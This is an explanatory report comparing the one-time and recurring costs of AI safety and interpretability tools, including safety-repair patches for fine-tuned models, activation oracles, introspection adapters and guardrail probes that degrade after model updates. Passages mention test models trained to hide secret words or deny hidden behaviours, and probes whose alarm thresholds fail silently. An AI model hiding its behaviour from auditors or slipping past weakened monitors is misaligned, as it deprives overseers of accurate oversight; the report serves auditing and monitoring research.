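*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives one-time and recurring costs for seven methods of protecting or repairing a model's safety training when users fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Companies that let users fine-tune a hosted model need to do this for each user's model, because fine-tuning can undo the safety training, sometimes even when the data is harmless.

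With TRACE, the company trains one patch, a small adapter, for each base model (the model users start from). At each step, it simulates a harmful user by training the base model a little on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, then trains the adapter to make the damaged model refuse harmful requests again while still doing ordinary tasks. Afterward, it discards the damaged model and adds the adapter to every user's model.

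The competing methods divide the work differently. For RESTA, the company trains a deliberately unsafe copy of the base model and uses the difference between the copy's weights and the base model's as its patch. SafeDelta uses a similar patch to find and suppress the parts of a user's changes that affect safety. OneShot needs no preparation, but the company has to briefly retrain every user's model on safety examples.

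Li and colleagues timed all seven methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta. The last column below applies the break-even formula to their times.

| Method | One-time cost (seconds) | Cost per user (seconds) | TRACE becomes cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 1,244.86 | 0.41 | – |
| RESTA | 140.25 | 6.71 | 176th user |
| OneShot | None | 14.99 | 86th user |
| SafeDelta | 216.61 | 26.86 | 39th user |
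| SafeLoRA | 217.66 | 123.08 | 9th user |
| EnchTable | 140.25 | 430.29 | 3rd user |
| SPF | None | 2,343.10 | 1st user |

TRACE takes 1,244.86 seconds once and 0.41 seconds per user, while RESTA takes 140.25 seconds once and 6.71 seconds per user. Their total times are equal at (1,244.86 − 140.25) ÷ (6.71 − 0.41), or about 175.3 users. After 175 users, RESTA has taken 1,314.50 seconds in total and TRACE 1,316.61. After 176, the totals are 1,321.21 and 1,317.02.

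Li and colleagues mention only one break-even point, against EnchTable after three users. It is correct but not very informative, because EnchTable takes as long to prepare as RESTA and 64 times as long per user, so a company that cared only about cost would never choose it. That company would use OneShot for up to 16 users, RESTA for 17 to 175, and TRACE for more. The other four methods are never the cheapest. A paper should give the break-even point against the cheapest rival, which here is 176 users.

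The same paper reports that TRACE reduces the time per user by 93.9% compared with RESTA. That figure leaves out the one-time cost. With it included, TRACE would reduce total time by 92% for 10,000 users and by 76% for 1,000 users, but would take almost 60% longer than RESTA for 100 users.

However, these methods are far from equally good. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on three harmful datasets and measured how often the repaired model responded safely to harmful requests:

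| Method | ShadowAlignment | PureBad | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18% | 10% | 11% |
| RESTA | 99% | 15% | 8% |
| SafeDelta | 18% | 12% | 15% |
| OneShot | 100% | 67% | 13% |
| TRACE | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RESTA had almost no effect on two of the three datasets. A stronger setting raised its safety rate on PureBad to 74.4%, but also cut the score of a harmless user's summarisation model from 50.4% to 6.3%. No tested setting made RESTA as good as TRACE, so there is no break-even point at equal quality. A company with 100 users would save time with RESTA but leave many of its models unsafe.

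TRACE's one-time cost also includes simulating a harmful user, and skipping this step would lower the cost but make the method almost useless. A patch trained on the undamaged base model, without the simulation, had a safety rate of only 16%. A patch trained only on the final, most damaged version of the model did even worse, at 9%.

### What the times leave out

Li and colleagues exclude the time needed to load and save models and to serve them through an API, because every method requires these steps. If the steps take the same time for each method, leaving them out doesn't change the break-even point, because they cancel when one method's total is subtracted from the other's.

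Shared costs change the ratio between the methods. In the table, RESTA takes 16 times as long per user as TRACE. If loading and saving a model added 60 seconds to each, the times would be 66.71 and 60.41 seconds, and TRACE would save only 9%. It would still save 6.30 seconds per user, so the difference between two methods is more reliable than the ratio when a paper leaves out shared costs.

Some of the missing costs apply to only one method. RESTA, unlike TRACE, needs a setting for how strongly to apply its patch, and a company would have to test several values to find a good one. Including those tests would raise RESTA's cost and make the break-even point earlier.

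The number of processors could move the break-even point much further in the other direction. The group ran its experiments on eight H800s but doesn't report how many each stage used. If preparing the patches used all eight and repairing a user's model used one, the extra cost of preparing TRACE would be eight times as high in GPU-seconds. TRACE would then be cheaper than RESTA from the 1,403rd user instead of the 176th. Times in seconds show how long people wait, but they measure cost only if every stage uses the same hardware.

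All of these costs are small. Even with eight GPUs in use throughout, preparing TRACE would take 2.8 GPU-hours, or less than $6 at $2 per GPU-hour. RESTA's extra time would cost about three cents per user. At these prices, the difference in safety should matter far more to a company than the break-even point.

### Costs per document and per task

For TRACE, each use counted in n is one user's model, while for the medical tool in *CARE* it is one document. The tool's developers set its thresholds for flagging possible errors during calibration, which *CARE* describes as "an offline, one-time cost".

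Hospital discharge summaries had the highest API costs, at $113.89 per 100 documents for calibration and $0.867 per document for deployment. A hospital that calibrated on 100 documents would have spent more on deployment than on calibration by the 132nd document it processed. After 10,000 documents, calibration would make up about 1% of the total. The recurring cost therefore deserves most of a buyer's attention, even though the one-time cost is more than 100 times the cost of processing one document.

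With the paper's settings, calibrating the method for finding omissions takes at least 19 documents, which would cost about $22 for discharge summaries. The researchers used 350, which comes to about $400. With more calibration documents, the tool can set its thresholds less cautiously, so clinicians have fewer sentences to review.

The API figures leave out the clinician's review, which is probably the largest recurring cost. For each discharge summary, the tool picks out an average of 236 sentences from the source records for a clinician to check. At any plausible wage, this costs much more than the 87 cents in API fees. For conversations between doctors and patients, replacing some of the hosted model's scores with those of a small local model would save a hospital less than two cents per document, but it would raise the share of source sentences to check from 29% to 57%, or about 14 extra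 sentences in a typical conversation.

The same formulas apply outside safety. *ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to do machine-learning engineering, such as editing the code that trains another model and testing whether the result improves. The paper reports that the model performs about as well as agents built on GPT-5 while using much less computation. Users don't have to train a GPT-5 agent, so the number of tasks needed to break even is the cost of training the small model divided by the saving on each task. With invented figures, if training cost $3,000 and each task cost $0.50 instead of $3.50, the small model would pay for itself after 1,000 tasks.

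The one-time cost in this case came from three stages. Liu and colleagues used an agent based on GPT-4o mini to collect examples of complete runs, trained their model to imitate such runs, and then improved it through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A single run can take hours, so they had the model practise individual steps from runs they had already collected. This made training cheaper but did not change the recurring cost of using the agent.

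### A method that needs no training

*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) presents the opposite case, a method called HARP that is cheap to set up but relatively expensive to use. HARP helps researchers work out what a model's activations represent. It is an alternative to two kinds of trained tool, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Activation oracles are the question-answering models from Karvonen and colleagues, and SAEs break activations down into many features that researchers can label.

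HARP uses a database instead. Balasubramanian and Feizi ran a model on about 3,900 documents and stored 26 million activations, each with the text around it. To interpret a new activation, a language-model agent looks up similar ones and proposes a concept that their texts share. It can then subtract that concept from the activation and search again for another.

Balasubramanian and Feizi describe HARP in their abstract as "substantially cheaper" because it needs no training, but they concede in their limitations section that each query costs more than a single pass through an SAE or an oracle. Both statements can be true, since the first is about the one-time cost F and the second is about the cost per query c. But a reader of the abstract alone could easily conclude that HARP is cheaper per query.

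The paper doesn't give the cost of a query in dollars, tokens or seconds, even in its appendix, although it answers yes to the NeurIPS checklist question about computing resources and adds, "Provided for each method". It does name the agent's model, GPT-4o mini, and the maximum number of steps for each task: one for finding a secret word that a model has learned to hide, five for detecting a particular concept, and 25 for listing the main concepts in an activation. Each call can produce up to 4,000 tokens, so 25 steps could produce 100,000 tokens of output. Typical use is probably much lower, but these limits don't cover input, which could cost more than the output.

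Nobody can calculate the break-even point without a cost per query, but a group that wants to ask only a few questions about a new model would almost certainly spend less with HARP than by training its own tool. The saving may be modest compared with training an oracle. Karvonen and colleagues needed 12 H100-hours for the final training run of an oracle on a Gemma model of the same size, or $30 at $2.50 an hour. If a HARP query costs one cent more than an oracle query, the oracle would recover that $30 within 3,000 queries, or within 300 if the difference is ten cents. The saving is much larger compared with SAEs, which require training on around a billion activations and then labelling the features.

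Although HARP is "training-free", it also has a one-time cost for building the database. Processing 26 million tokens with a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP by the formula for a forward pass, or 20 minutes on an H100 at 40% of its peak speed. Storing and indexing the activations takes more time, and each model and layer needs its own database, but the setup is still cheap.

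The comparison also depends on who trains the rival tools. Balasubramanian and Feizi used an SAE and an oracle that other researchers had already released, which anyone can download without paying for training. HARP costs more than the released oracle both to set up and per query, so it never becomes cheaper. The cost difference between HARP and the SAE may be small for some tasks, since turning the SAE's features into an answer also took a call to a small language model. The claim in the abstract is therefore most useful for models that have no released tools.

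Researchers might choose HARP for its performance as well as its cost. It was better than both alternatives at finding and detecting concepts, though the oracle identified more of the secret words, scoring 80% to HARP's 73%. A researcher might reasonably pay more per query for better answers, but would first need to know the difference in cost.

### Arguments for separating the costs

The main reason to report F and c separately is that a single total doesn't show how the number of users affects which method is faster. For 10 users, TRACE takes 1,249 seconds in total and RESTA takes 207. For 10,000 users, TRACE takes 5,345 seconds and RESTA takes 67,240. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons could lead readers with a different number of users to the wrong conclusion about which method is faster.

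Separate figures also help because different people often pay the two costs. The developers of a released tool pay to train it, and its users pay only to run it. Even when one company pays both, the one-time cost shouldn't affect its decisions after it has been paid. If the invented group has already spent the $5,080 to build its probe, it should choose between the probe and a hosted model based only on future costs and quality.

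### How the label "one-time" can mislead

The most serious objection to this separation is that calling an expense "one-time" can make it seem unimportant. Authors often add that the cost can be spread over many users, but this is true only if the method has many users. A service with 1,000 requests a day might never recover the cost of the hypothetical probe.

The label "one-time" can also be wrong, or at least incomplete, because a cost may be one-time only within a single setting. CARE needs new calibration in each new setting, and its developers recalibrated it for each of the four summarising models they tested. Calibrating it on 100 documents for each of the paper's five document types would cost $155 in API charges, and another summarising model would mean paying again. Similarly, a TRACE patch fits one base model. A company offering ten base models with similar costs would have to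 train ten patches, and each would need 176 users of its own to become cheaper than RESTA.

The same work can be a one-time or a recurring cost, depending on how people organise it. To detect a concept, HARP's agent writes 25 pairs of sentences, one with the concept and one without, and uses the difference in their activations to build a kind of probe. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this on 768 examples covering ten concepts. They built one probe per concept and reused it, so they needed only ten. In their instructions for the agent, they warn that it rebuilds the probe each time someone calls it, and that nobody should run it that way over a full dataset. The same test would then have required 768 probes, about 77 times as many.

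These are good reasons to say what triggers a one-time cost, such as a new base model or a new hospital. Going back to a single total would hide the same problems.

### Amortised figures and the number of uses

An amortised cost combines one-time and recurring costs in a single number, but unlike separate figures, it depends on n, the number of uses over which authors choose to spread the one-time cost.

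*AIM* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. The paper isn't about safety, but it reports costs in unusual detail. In AIM, several language-model agents debate the answer to a question about an image, a recording or a video. The agents can exchange evidence as text, as a graph of how objects or events relate, or as pieces of the original input. A small program called a router picks one of the seven possible combinations of these formats for each question.

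To collect training data for the routers, the researchers ran all seven combinations on 1,000 questions and recorded which gave correct answers and how many tokens each used. This took 172.64 million tokens and cost about $195. Training the routers on this data took 48 seconds on one GPU.

Fan and colleagues then divided the one-time cost by the number of questions in their own evaluation. They don't state the question counts alongside the amortised costs, but dividing the totals by the amortised costs gives the counts. The last column shows the amortised costs if each router handled 10,000 questions.

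| Type of question | One-time cost (tokens) | Implied number of questions | Published amortised cost (tokens) | Amortised over 10,000 questions (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 27.73 million | About 259,000 | 107 | 2,773 |
| Audio | 7.56 million | About 5,200 | 1,443 | 756 |
| Video | 137.35 million | About 7,100 | 19,337 | 13,735 |

The audio router cost about a quarter as much to train as the image router, but its published amortised cost is 13 times as high, only because the researchers tested the image router on about 50 times as many questions. If each training cost were spread over the same number of questions, the audio router's amortised cost would be lower. The size of a test set is a poor guide to how many questions a user will ask, so the image router's published figure of 107 tokens would mislead anyone planning to use that router for a few thousand questions.

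Fan and colleagues also publish the one-time totals, so readers can redo the division with their own numbers, which they couldn't do from the amortised costs alone.

They also calculate a break-even point, which doesn't depend on an assumed number of uses. On NextQA, a set of questions about videos, AIM used 48,636 tokens per question, while the most accurate fixed combination used 99,765. AIM therefore saves 51,129 tokens per question and recovers the cost of its video router after about 2,686 questions. It was also slightly more accurate, at 78.8% compared with 77.2%.

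But NextQA is an especially favourable example. The same calculation gives very different answers for other sets of questions, if each has to recover the full cost of its router:

| Questions | Most accurate fixed combination (tokens per question) | AIM (tokens per question) | Questions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| NextQA (video) | 99,765 | 48,636 | About 2,700 |
| OKVQA (images) | 9,773 | 6,775 | About 9,200 |
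| DCASE (audio) | 3,967 | 3,891 | About 99,500 |
| GQA (images) | 6,060 | 6,334 | Never |

On DCASE, AIM saves only 76 tokens per question. Retraining the router with different random seeds changed AIM's use by around 50 tokens, so the true break-even point could be far from 99,500. On GQA, AIM uses more tokens than the fixed combination, so it can't recover its one-time cost. Its accuracy there is higher, at 80.1% compared with 77.6%, and users have to decide whether that is worth the cost.

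## Reusing a trained tool on later checkpoints

A one-time cost is easier to justify if the tool outlives the model it was built for. Developers who release a new checkpoint every few weeks would like to train a probe once and keep it. The argument for sharing its cost among checkpoints has three steps:

1. A group trains a tool once, on one checkpoint.
2. Later checkpoints resemble that one, so the tool works on them without retraining.
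3. The group can therefore divide the training cost by the number of checkpoints.

Only testing can show whether a tool works on later checkpoints, because the result depends heavily on the tool and on how the model has changed.

### Tools reused on fine-tuned models

Karvonen and colleagues train each activation oracle, a question-answering model, on the activations of an ordinary chat model. They then use the oracle unchanged on fine-tuned versions of that chat model, even though its training data included no activations from fine-tuned models.

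One test uses 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Training the Gemma oracle cost $30, or $1.50 per version when it is shared across all 20. Training a separate oracle for each version would cost $600.

The reused oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other method that examines a model's internals. The result depends a lot on the setup. The oracle scored 21% when given activations from the whole prompt, but the researchers found that activations from a single token could work better. In the HARP study, an oracle scored 80% on secret words. On a test of whether a model was following hidden instructions, the reused oracle scored 59% and the best other method that examines internals scored 52%.

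Reusing the oracle also avoided some work on each new model. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, and an auditing agent had to work out what had changed. The agent did about as well with the oracle as with an existing method, averaging 2 out of 5 with each. But the oracle needed no tuning, while the existing method needed about 100 trial runs to tune its settings.

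These results show that an oracle can be useful on a model it wasn't trained on, but not how much accuracy is lost by reusing it instead of retraining it. The main comparisons are with other methods, not with an oracle retrained on each fine-tuned model. Each fine-tuned model was also altered in only one or a few ways. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that realistic post-training changes a model much more, and that their oracles often give wrong guesses with no sign of uncertainty. An auditor would have to spend time checking the answers, which is a recurring cost.

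In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of a model to have known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the model and ask what it has learned.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit to them. An agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

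This adapter has a much larger one-time cost than its size suggests. The version tested on AuditBench was trained on 598 models in six categories, or nearly 11 for every AuditBench model audited, and most of them were fine-tuned to have a particular behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues have released their adapters, models and datasets, so another group auditing versions of Llama-3.3-70B can avoid that cost. A group with a different base model would have to fine-tune a new collection of models.

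An adapter also detects behaviours added after its training more often than behaviours the model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours under both conditions. The model described them in 22% and 26% of responses when the researchers added them after training the adapter, and in 8% and 10% when the base model had them throughout the adapter's training. A developer who reuses an adapter for years could therefore keep missing a problem that the original checkpoint had.

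### Probes reused during training

Reusing a trained tool is harder across checkpoints from a model's original training than across fine-tuned versions of one finished model, because the weights can change a great deal between checkpoints. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes on early checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open language model, to predict how later ones would perform on mathematics, coding and general knowledge benchmarks. These probes aren't a safety method, but a probe that tracked dangerous abilities would have the same cost structure.

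In an ordinary evaluation, the model writes several answers to each question and a program grades them. The probe predicts the chance of a correct answer from the model's activations on the question alone, which cuts the time per checkpoint from 47 minutes to 3.

One probe design was almost as accurate on the final checkpoint as on the one it was trained on, but the other became less accurate. The researchers measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe made of a small network that reads the hidden states of every layer scored 0.76 on the checkpoint it was trained on, at 200,000 steps, and 0.75 on the final one. A probe that used LoRA fell from 0.67 to 0.57. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the LoRA probe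 learning corrections to particular weights, which go out of date as those weights change.

The drop from 47 minutes to three leaves out both labelling and training. To collect labels, the group had to run an ordinary evaluation on the training questions, with several answers to each. Liu and colleagues report these times separately:

| OLMo 3 version | Collecting labels | Training the probe | Speed-up per evaluation | Evaluations needed to break even |
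|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.9 hours | 2.5 hours | 15.6 times | 12 |
| Instruct | 35.5 hours | 2.6 hours | 61.4 times | 11 |
| Think | 112 hours | 2.6 hours | 231.8 times | 9 |

The paper gives the break-even points for the Instruct and Think versions. For the base version, dividing the extra 8.4 hours by the 0.73 hours saved per evaluation gives 11.5, so the probe takes less total time from the 12th evaluation onward. The paper's main test of reuse covers only eight base checkpoints. Evaluating those in the ordinary way would take about 6.2 hours, while building and using the probe would take 8.8. For 100 checkpoints, the probe would take 13.4 hours instead of 78. That saves 83% of the time, compared with the 94% that the times per checkpoint suggest.

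A fair comparison would also include ordinary evaluation on fewer questions, which costs less. Liu and colleagues tried this with 2% of the questions, so that 50 evaluations would cost about as much as the probe. The probe estimated the full score more accurately overall. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it was off by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the small sample.

The probe is much less reliable for estimating how far performance has fallen. The researchers damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, which cut its real average score from 49.8% to 29.2%. The predicted average fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%, less than a third of the true drop. AUROC barely changed, so the probe still ranked questions by how likely the damaged model was to get them right, but it greatly overestimated how many the model would get right. Its predictions may be good enough for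 an early warning, but not for publishing as scores.

### Compressed models and different models

Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train, so reusing them would save a lot. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B by setting half of their main weights to zero. Autoencoders trained on the original models still worked on the pruned ones, and were only slightly worse than autoencoders trained from scratch on the pruned models. Readers deciding whether to reuse a tool need this comparison with a retrained one, though both models tested here are small.

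Moving a probe to an unrelated model is harder, because every model has its own internal coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) found that ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance. The paper's alternative describes each example by how close its activations are to those of 300 or 600 fixed reference examples. Any model can process the same reference examples, so a probe can use these distances as input whichever model they come from. A new model needs only one pass over the reference examples, with no labels.

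Bakker and Louizos argue that reuse "amortizes probe development costs". On average, their transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC of a probe trained on the new model. They also degraded less than ordinary probes when the researchers fine-tuned or quantized a model. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, where a newly trained probe scored 0.960. That would let a group develop probes on a model that is much cheaper to run.

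But some transfers failed completely. A transferred probe that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on that model scored about 0.78. Transferring a probe requires no labels from the new model, but detecting a failure does, so the cost of reuse should include the cost of this check.

### How often probes go stale

The strongest evidence against reuse comes from ordinary linear probes, the kind most like the invented group's. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained these probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests that a model should refuse. It then changed the models in 12 ways and retested the same probes, which gave 2,520 cases across six layers and five versions of each probe.

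| Change to the model | Cases | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (all types) | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to keep a model's outputs the same, and it apparently leaves the activations close to where they were. The frequency of large drops also varied by task, from 57% of cases for personal information to only 8% for the probe based on requests a model should refuse.

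The evidence is narrower than the number of cases suggests. The cases come from only two models, and merging an adapter into the weights caused almost exactly the same failures as leaving it separate, so those 720 cases add little. The percentages also average over all six layers, whereas a developer would use the layer that worked best. Still, the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is large and holds in both models. A paper that showed reuse only on quantized copies would provide very little evidence about fine-tuned ones.

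Most of the failures were repairable. Duan recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC by retraining probes on the updated models, so the information was still there but in a slightly different form. A cheaper repair, called realignment, needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped activations.

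Duan tried realignment in a separate set of 216 cases, of which 111 needed repair, and it worked in all 111. The standard for success was lenient, since a probe had to regain only half of its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70, but typical results were much better. Probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

Duan also trained a predictor to identify which probes would fail before anyone tested them. When the budget covered checking only 30% of cases, using its ranking to choose which ones found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in probe performance than simpler methods did. The predictor had little advantage over a lookup table on a model it wasn't trained on, which is when a developer would most want help. Duan recommends using it to decide what to check first, not as a substitute for checking.

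### When the alarm threshold fails

AUROC can miss a serious failure because it measures only whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. A working filter also needs a threshold above which it flags a prompt. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but the filter flags many more harmless prompts.

Shire and Kim showed in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026) that updating a publicly released model can change how often a probe raises false alarms. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with a later version. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

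In the worst case, updating Mistral-7B from its base version to its chat version raised the share of harmless prompts falsely flagged from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Updating from one chat version to the next instead cut the share of harmful prompts detected from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0043. None of the 18 probes counted as stale by Duan's criteria.

The risk may depend on where a model is in its development. False alarms doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the study's first set, most of which went from a base model to a chat model. They doubled in only two of nine in the second set, which covered later releases and steps in post-training. But the researchers also changed how they presented prompts between the sets, so they don't attribute the difference to the type of update.

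Shire and Kim also found that reuse can be unsafe even when two models closely resemble each other. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard measure of how similarly two models represent the same prompts never fell below 0.993 out of 1 at any layer tested, yet false alarms more than tripled. A short update can also do more damage than a long one. When they fine-tuned a model for 25, 100 and 400 steps, thresholds were furthest off after 25.

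Failures like these can cost more than retraining the probe. Suppose the invented group's service receives a million harmless requests a day, and GPT-5.6 Sol rechecks each one the probe flags, at $0.0032 per request. The rechecks cost $32 a day at a false alarm rate of 1.01% and $484 a day at 15.12%. The extra $452 is about nine times the cost of retraining the probe, and the group would pay it every day until someone noticed the problem.

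To fix the threshold, a developer can keep 1,000 of the harmless prompts used to set it, run them through the new model, and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This needs no new labels and should take no more than a few minutes on an H100. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report the result, resetting the threshold brought false alarms back to within about 2% of the target rate. The probe may still detect less than before. After the worst update, a probe that had caught 39.6% of harmful prompts caught 35.1% with its new threshold.

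Realignment was much less reliable for this purpose. With one way of fitting the map, the false-alarm rate was still too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in every model tested. With another, it was off by that much in three to six of nine models, depending on the set of models. Realignment therefore restored the probes' rankings in Duan's 111 successes, but a filter may still need a new threshold before it can be used.

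### Adding refresh costs to the formula

The earlier formula, total cost = F + nc, has no place for any of this work. Let m be the number of later checkpoints, k the cost of checking the tool on each one, q the share of checkpoints on which it needs repair, and r the cost of a repair. Then:

total cost = F + m(k + qr) + nc

Here n counts the uses across all checkpoints. Leaving out nc, the average cost for each of the m + 1 checkpoints is:

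average cost = (F + m(k + qr)) ÷ (m + 1)

As the number of checkpoints grows, this average approaches k + qr rather than zero. Dividing F by the number of checkpoints gives the correct average only if checks are free and the tool never fails.

Suppose the invented group updates its chat model 24 times in a year. For each update, it labels 200 recent requests to test the probe. The labeling takes 200 minutes and costs $100 at $30 an hour. If the probe fails, the group retrains it on the original labels for $50 and runs the same test again at almost no cost. Suppose the probe fails for 43% of updates, the rate of large drops that Duan found after LoRA fine-tuning. The average refresh cost is then $100 + 0.43 × $50, or $121.50 per update.

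| Approach | Cost of 24 updates | Total with the original $5,080 | Average per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the probe without checking it | $0 | $5,080 | $203 |
| Check every time and retrain when necessary | $2,916 | $7,996 | $320 |
| Check and retrain every time | $3,600 | $8,680 | $347 |
| Label and train from scratch every time, without further checks | $121,920 | $127,000 | $5,080 |

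The fair comparison is between the two middle rows, where reusing the probe saves $684, or about 8%. Comparing the top and bottom rows gives a saving of 96%, but nearly all of that comes from keeping the labels, and the 10,000 requests don't need relabeling just because the model changed.

Checking also costs far more than repair in this example. If only 1.9% of updates caused a failure, as with quantization, the total would fall by less than $500. A stored test set would make the checks almost free and would show whether the new model had broken the probe, but not whether the probe still suited what users were asking.

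The OLMo 3 probe's labels record whether a particular checkpoint answered each question correctly, so retraining it for a later checkpoint would require new labels and take the full 8.4 hours. Reuse therefore saves much more than it does for the invented group. But the obvious way to check a reused probe is an ordinary evaluation, which takes 0.78 hours and is what the probe is supposed to replace. With 100 checkpoints, checking every one would bring the total to 91.4 hours, more than the 78 hours of ordinary evaluation alone. Checking every tenth would bring it to 21.2 hours and reduce the saving from 83% to 73%. Each retraining would add another 8.4 hours.

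### What to show before dividing the cost

An author who wants to divide the training cost by the number of checkpoints should first show that the tool works on them. The evidence should include:

- which later models the authors tested, and whether each was quantized, fine-tuned, trained for longer or newly released
- how well the unchanged tool did on each, next to a tool retrained on that model
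- for a filter, the false alarms and detections at the original threshold, as well as AUROC
- how many models needed a repair, what counted as a successful one, and what the checks and repairs cost
- what retraining would cost if the group kept its labels and other reusable data

A paper that divides a tool's cost across checkpoints should count only the checkpoints on which the tool worked, and should add the cost of any repairs to the total. If a developer expects to release 100 more checkpoints, the paper should present that number as a forecast.

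Liu and colleagues come closest to this standard. They compare reused probes with newly trained ones, report the setup times, and calculate when the Instruct and Think probes break even. For activation oracles and introspection adapters, the evidence supports sharing the cost among narrowly fine-tuned versions of one base model. For an ordinary linear probe on a model that its developer keeps fine-tuning, authors should assume that the probe needs checking after every update and include those checks in the reported cost.

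## Writing a cost statement others can use

Even a correct total cost is of little use to readers who cannot recalculate it with their own wages, prices and numbers of users. To do that, they need the separate figures behind the total. Several papers from 2026 come close to providing them.

### Totals that readers can scale

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to tell whether a language model that trains on its own answers has gained any ability. Answers vary so much between attempts that even an untrained model can appear to improve. The group therefore sampled 128 answers to each problem before training and after each of three rounds. Their cost table totals $3,171 for 48 runs, 3.44 million samples and 5.3 billion generated tokens. It has a line for each kind of experiment, including one of about $90 for pilots. The $266 line for one training method includes three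 runs in which the model collapsed into endless repetition.

Another group could use this table to plan its own study. The three main audits cost $1,465, or about $488 each. Each used 1,163 problems × 128 samples × 4 evaluations, or about 595,000 samples, averaging about 1,360 tokens per sample. At the table's average price of about $0.60 per million tokens, a smaller audit with 500 problems, 64 samples and two evaluations would cost about $52.

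Xu and colleagues conclude that sampling cost much more than training, and that the design of the evaluation determines almost the entire budget of such an audit. To produce its training data in a main audit, a self-training model wrote at most eight answers to each of 256 problems in each of three rounds. At up to 2,048 tokens per answer, this cost no more than about $8 of the $488. A company using self-training would pay for this sampling and for training, but the table doesn't separate those costs from the cost of checking whether the method works.

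The table also combines sampling and training in one price. Every line above $10 comes to 58 to 60 cents per million generated tokens, even for runs with no training. This fits the finding that training was cheap, but the figures would look the same if they excluded training. A dated list of prices for each model would show whether they include it.

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained small classifiers to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They report a total bill of $88.60 for 109 hours on rented RTX 4090 processors, which works out to about 81 cents per GPU-hour. The bill includes pilots, follow-up experiments, setup and downloads, so it is nearly the project's full computing cost. They list another 8.65 hours of early pilots on a laptop separately.

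The main experiment took 45.11 of the 109 hours, and a table breaks down those 45.11 hours by type of classifier. For example, 30 runs of one type took 7.14 hours, so a single run took about 14 minutes and cost 19 cents. These figures include testing each classifier on 57,669 prompts, so training alone would cost less.

The group spent another 2.19 hours of the main experiment testing five setups that involved no training. If each setup classified all 57,669 prompts, the average cost was about $6 per million prompts. This is the closest the statement comes to a recurring cost, but it averages very different models. Three setups used a model with 8 billion parameters, and two used models about a twentieth of that size. With a separate time for each setup, readers could have worked out what each one costs to run.

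The study doesn't break down the other 64 hours, although they include the search that decided one of its main results. The group compared LoRA adapters with training all of a model's weights. At learning rates taken from earlier work, LoRA scored 2.06 percentage points lower on one type of model. After an equal search for each method's best learning rate, the two were equivalent, with LoRA 0.37 points ahead. The search took 60 runs, so at 14 minutes each it would have needed about 14 hours and cost $12. Authors should list a search like this separately, because a group that skipped it could reach a different conclusion.

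The $88.60 also depends on free labels from Aegis 2.0, the public dataset used to train the classifiers. It has 33,416 items with at least three human labels each. At the invented group's rate of 50 cents a label, three labels per item would cost about $50,000. A group with its own definition of harm would have to pay for new labels and could spend far more on them than on computing.

### Separating the method from the study

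Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained image generators on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They tested the generators mostly on prompts designed to produce unsafe images. Removing every training image that a safety classifier flagged lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6%. Their appendix lists the computing for the original experiments by activity:

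| Activity | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Labelling 7.94 million training images | 370 |
| Training 21 models from scratch | 2,581 |
| Fine-tuning seven models | 235 |
| Generating about a million images | 142 |
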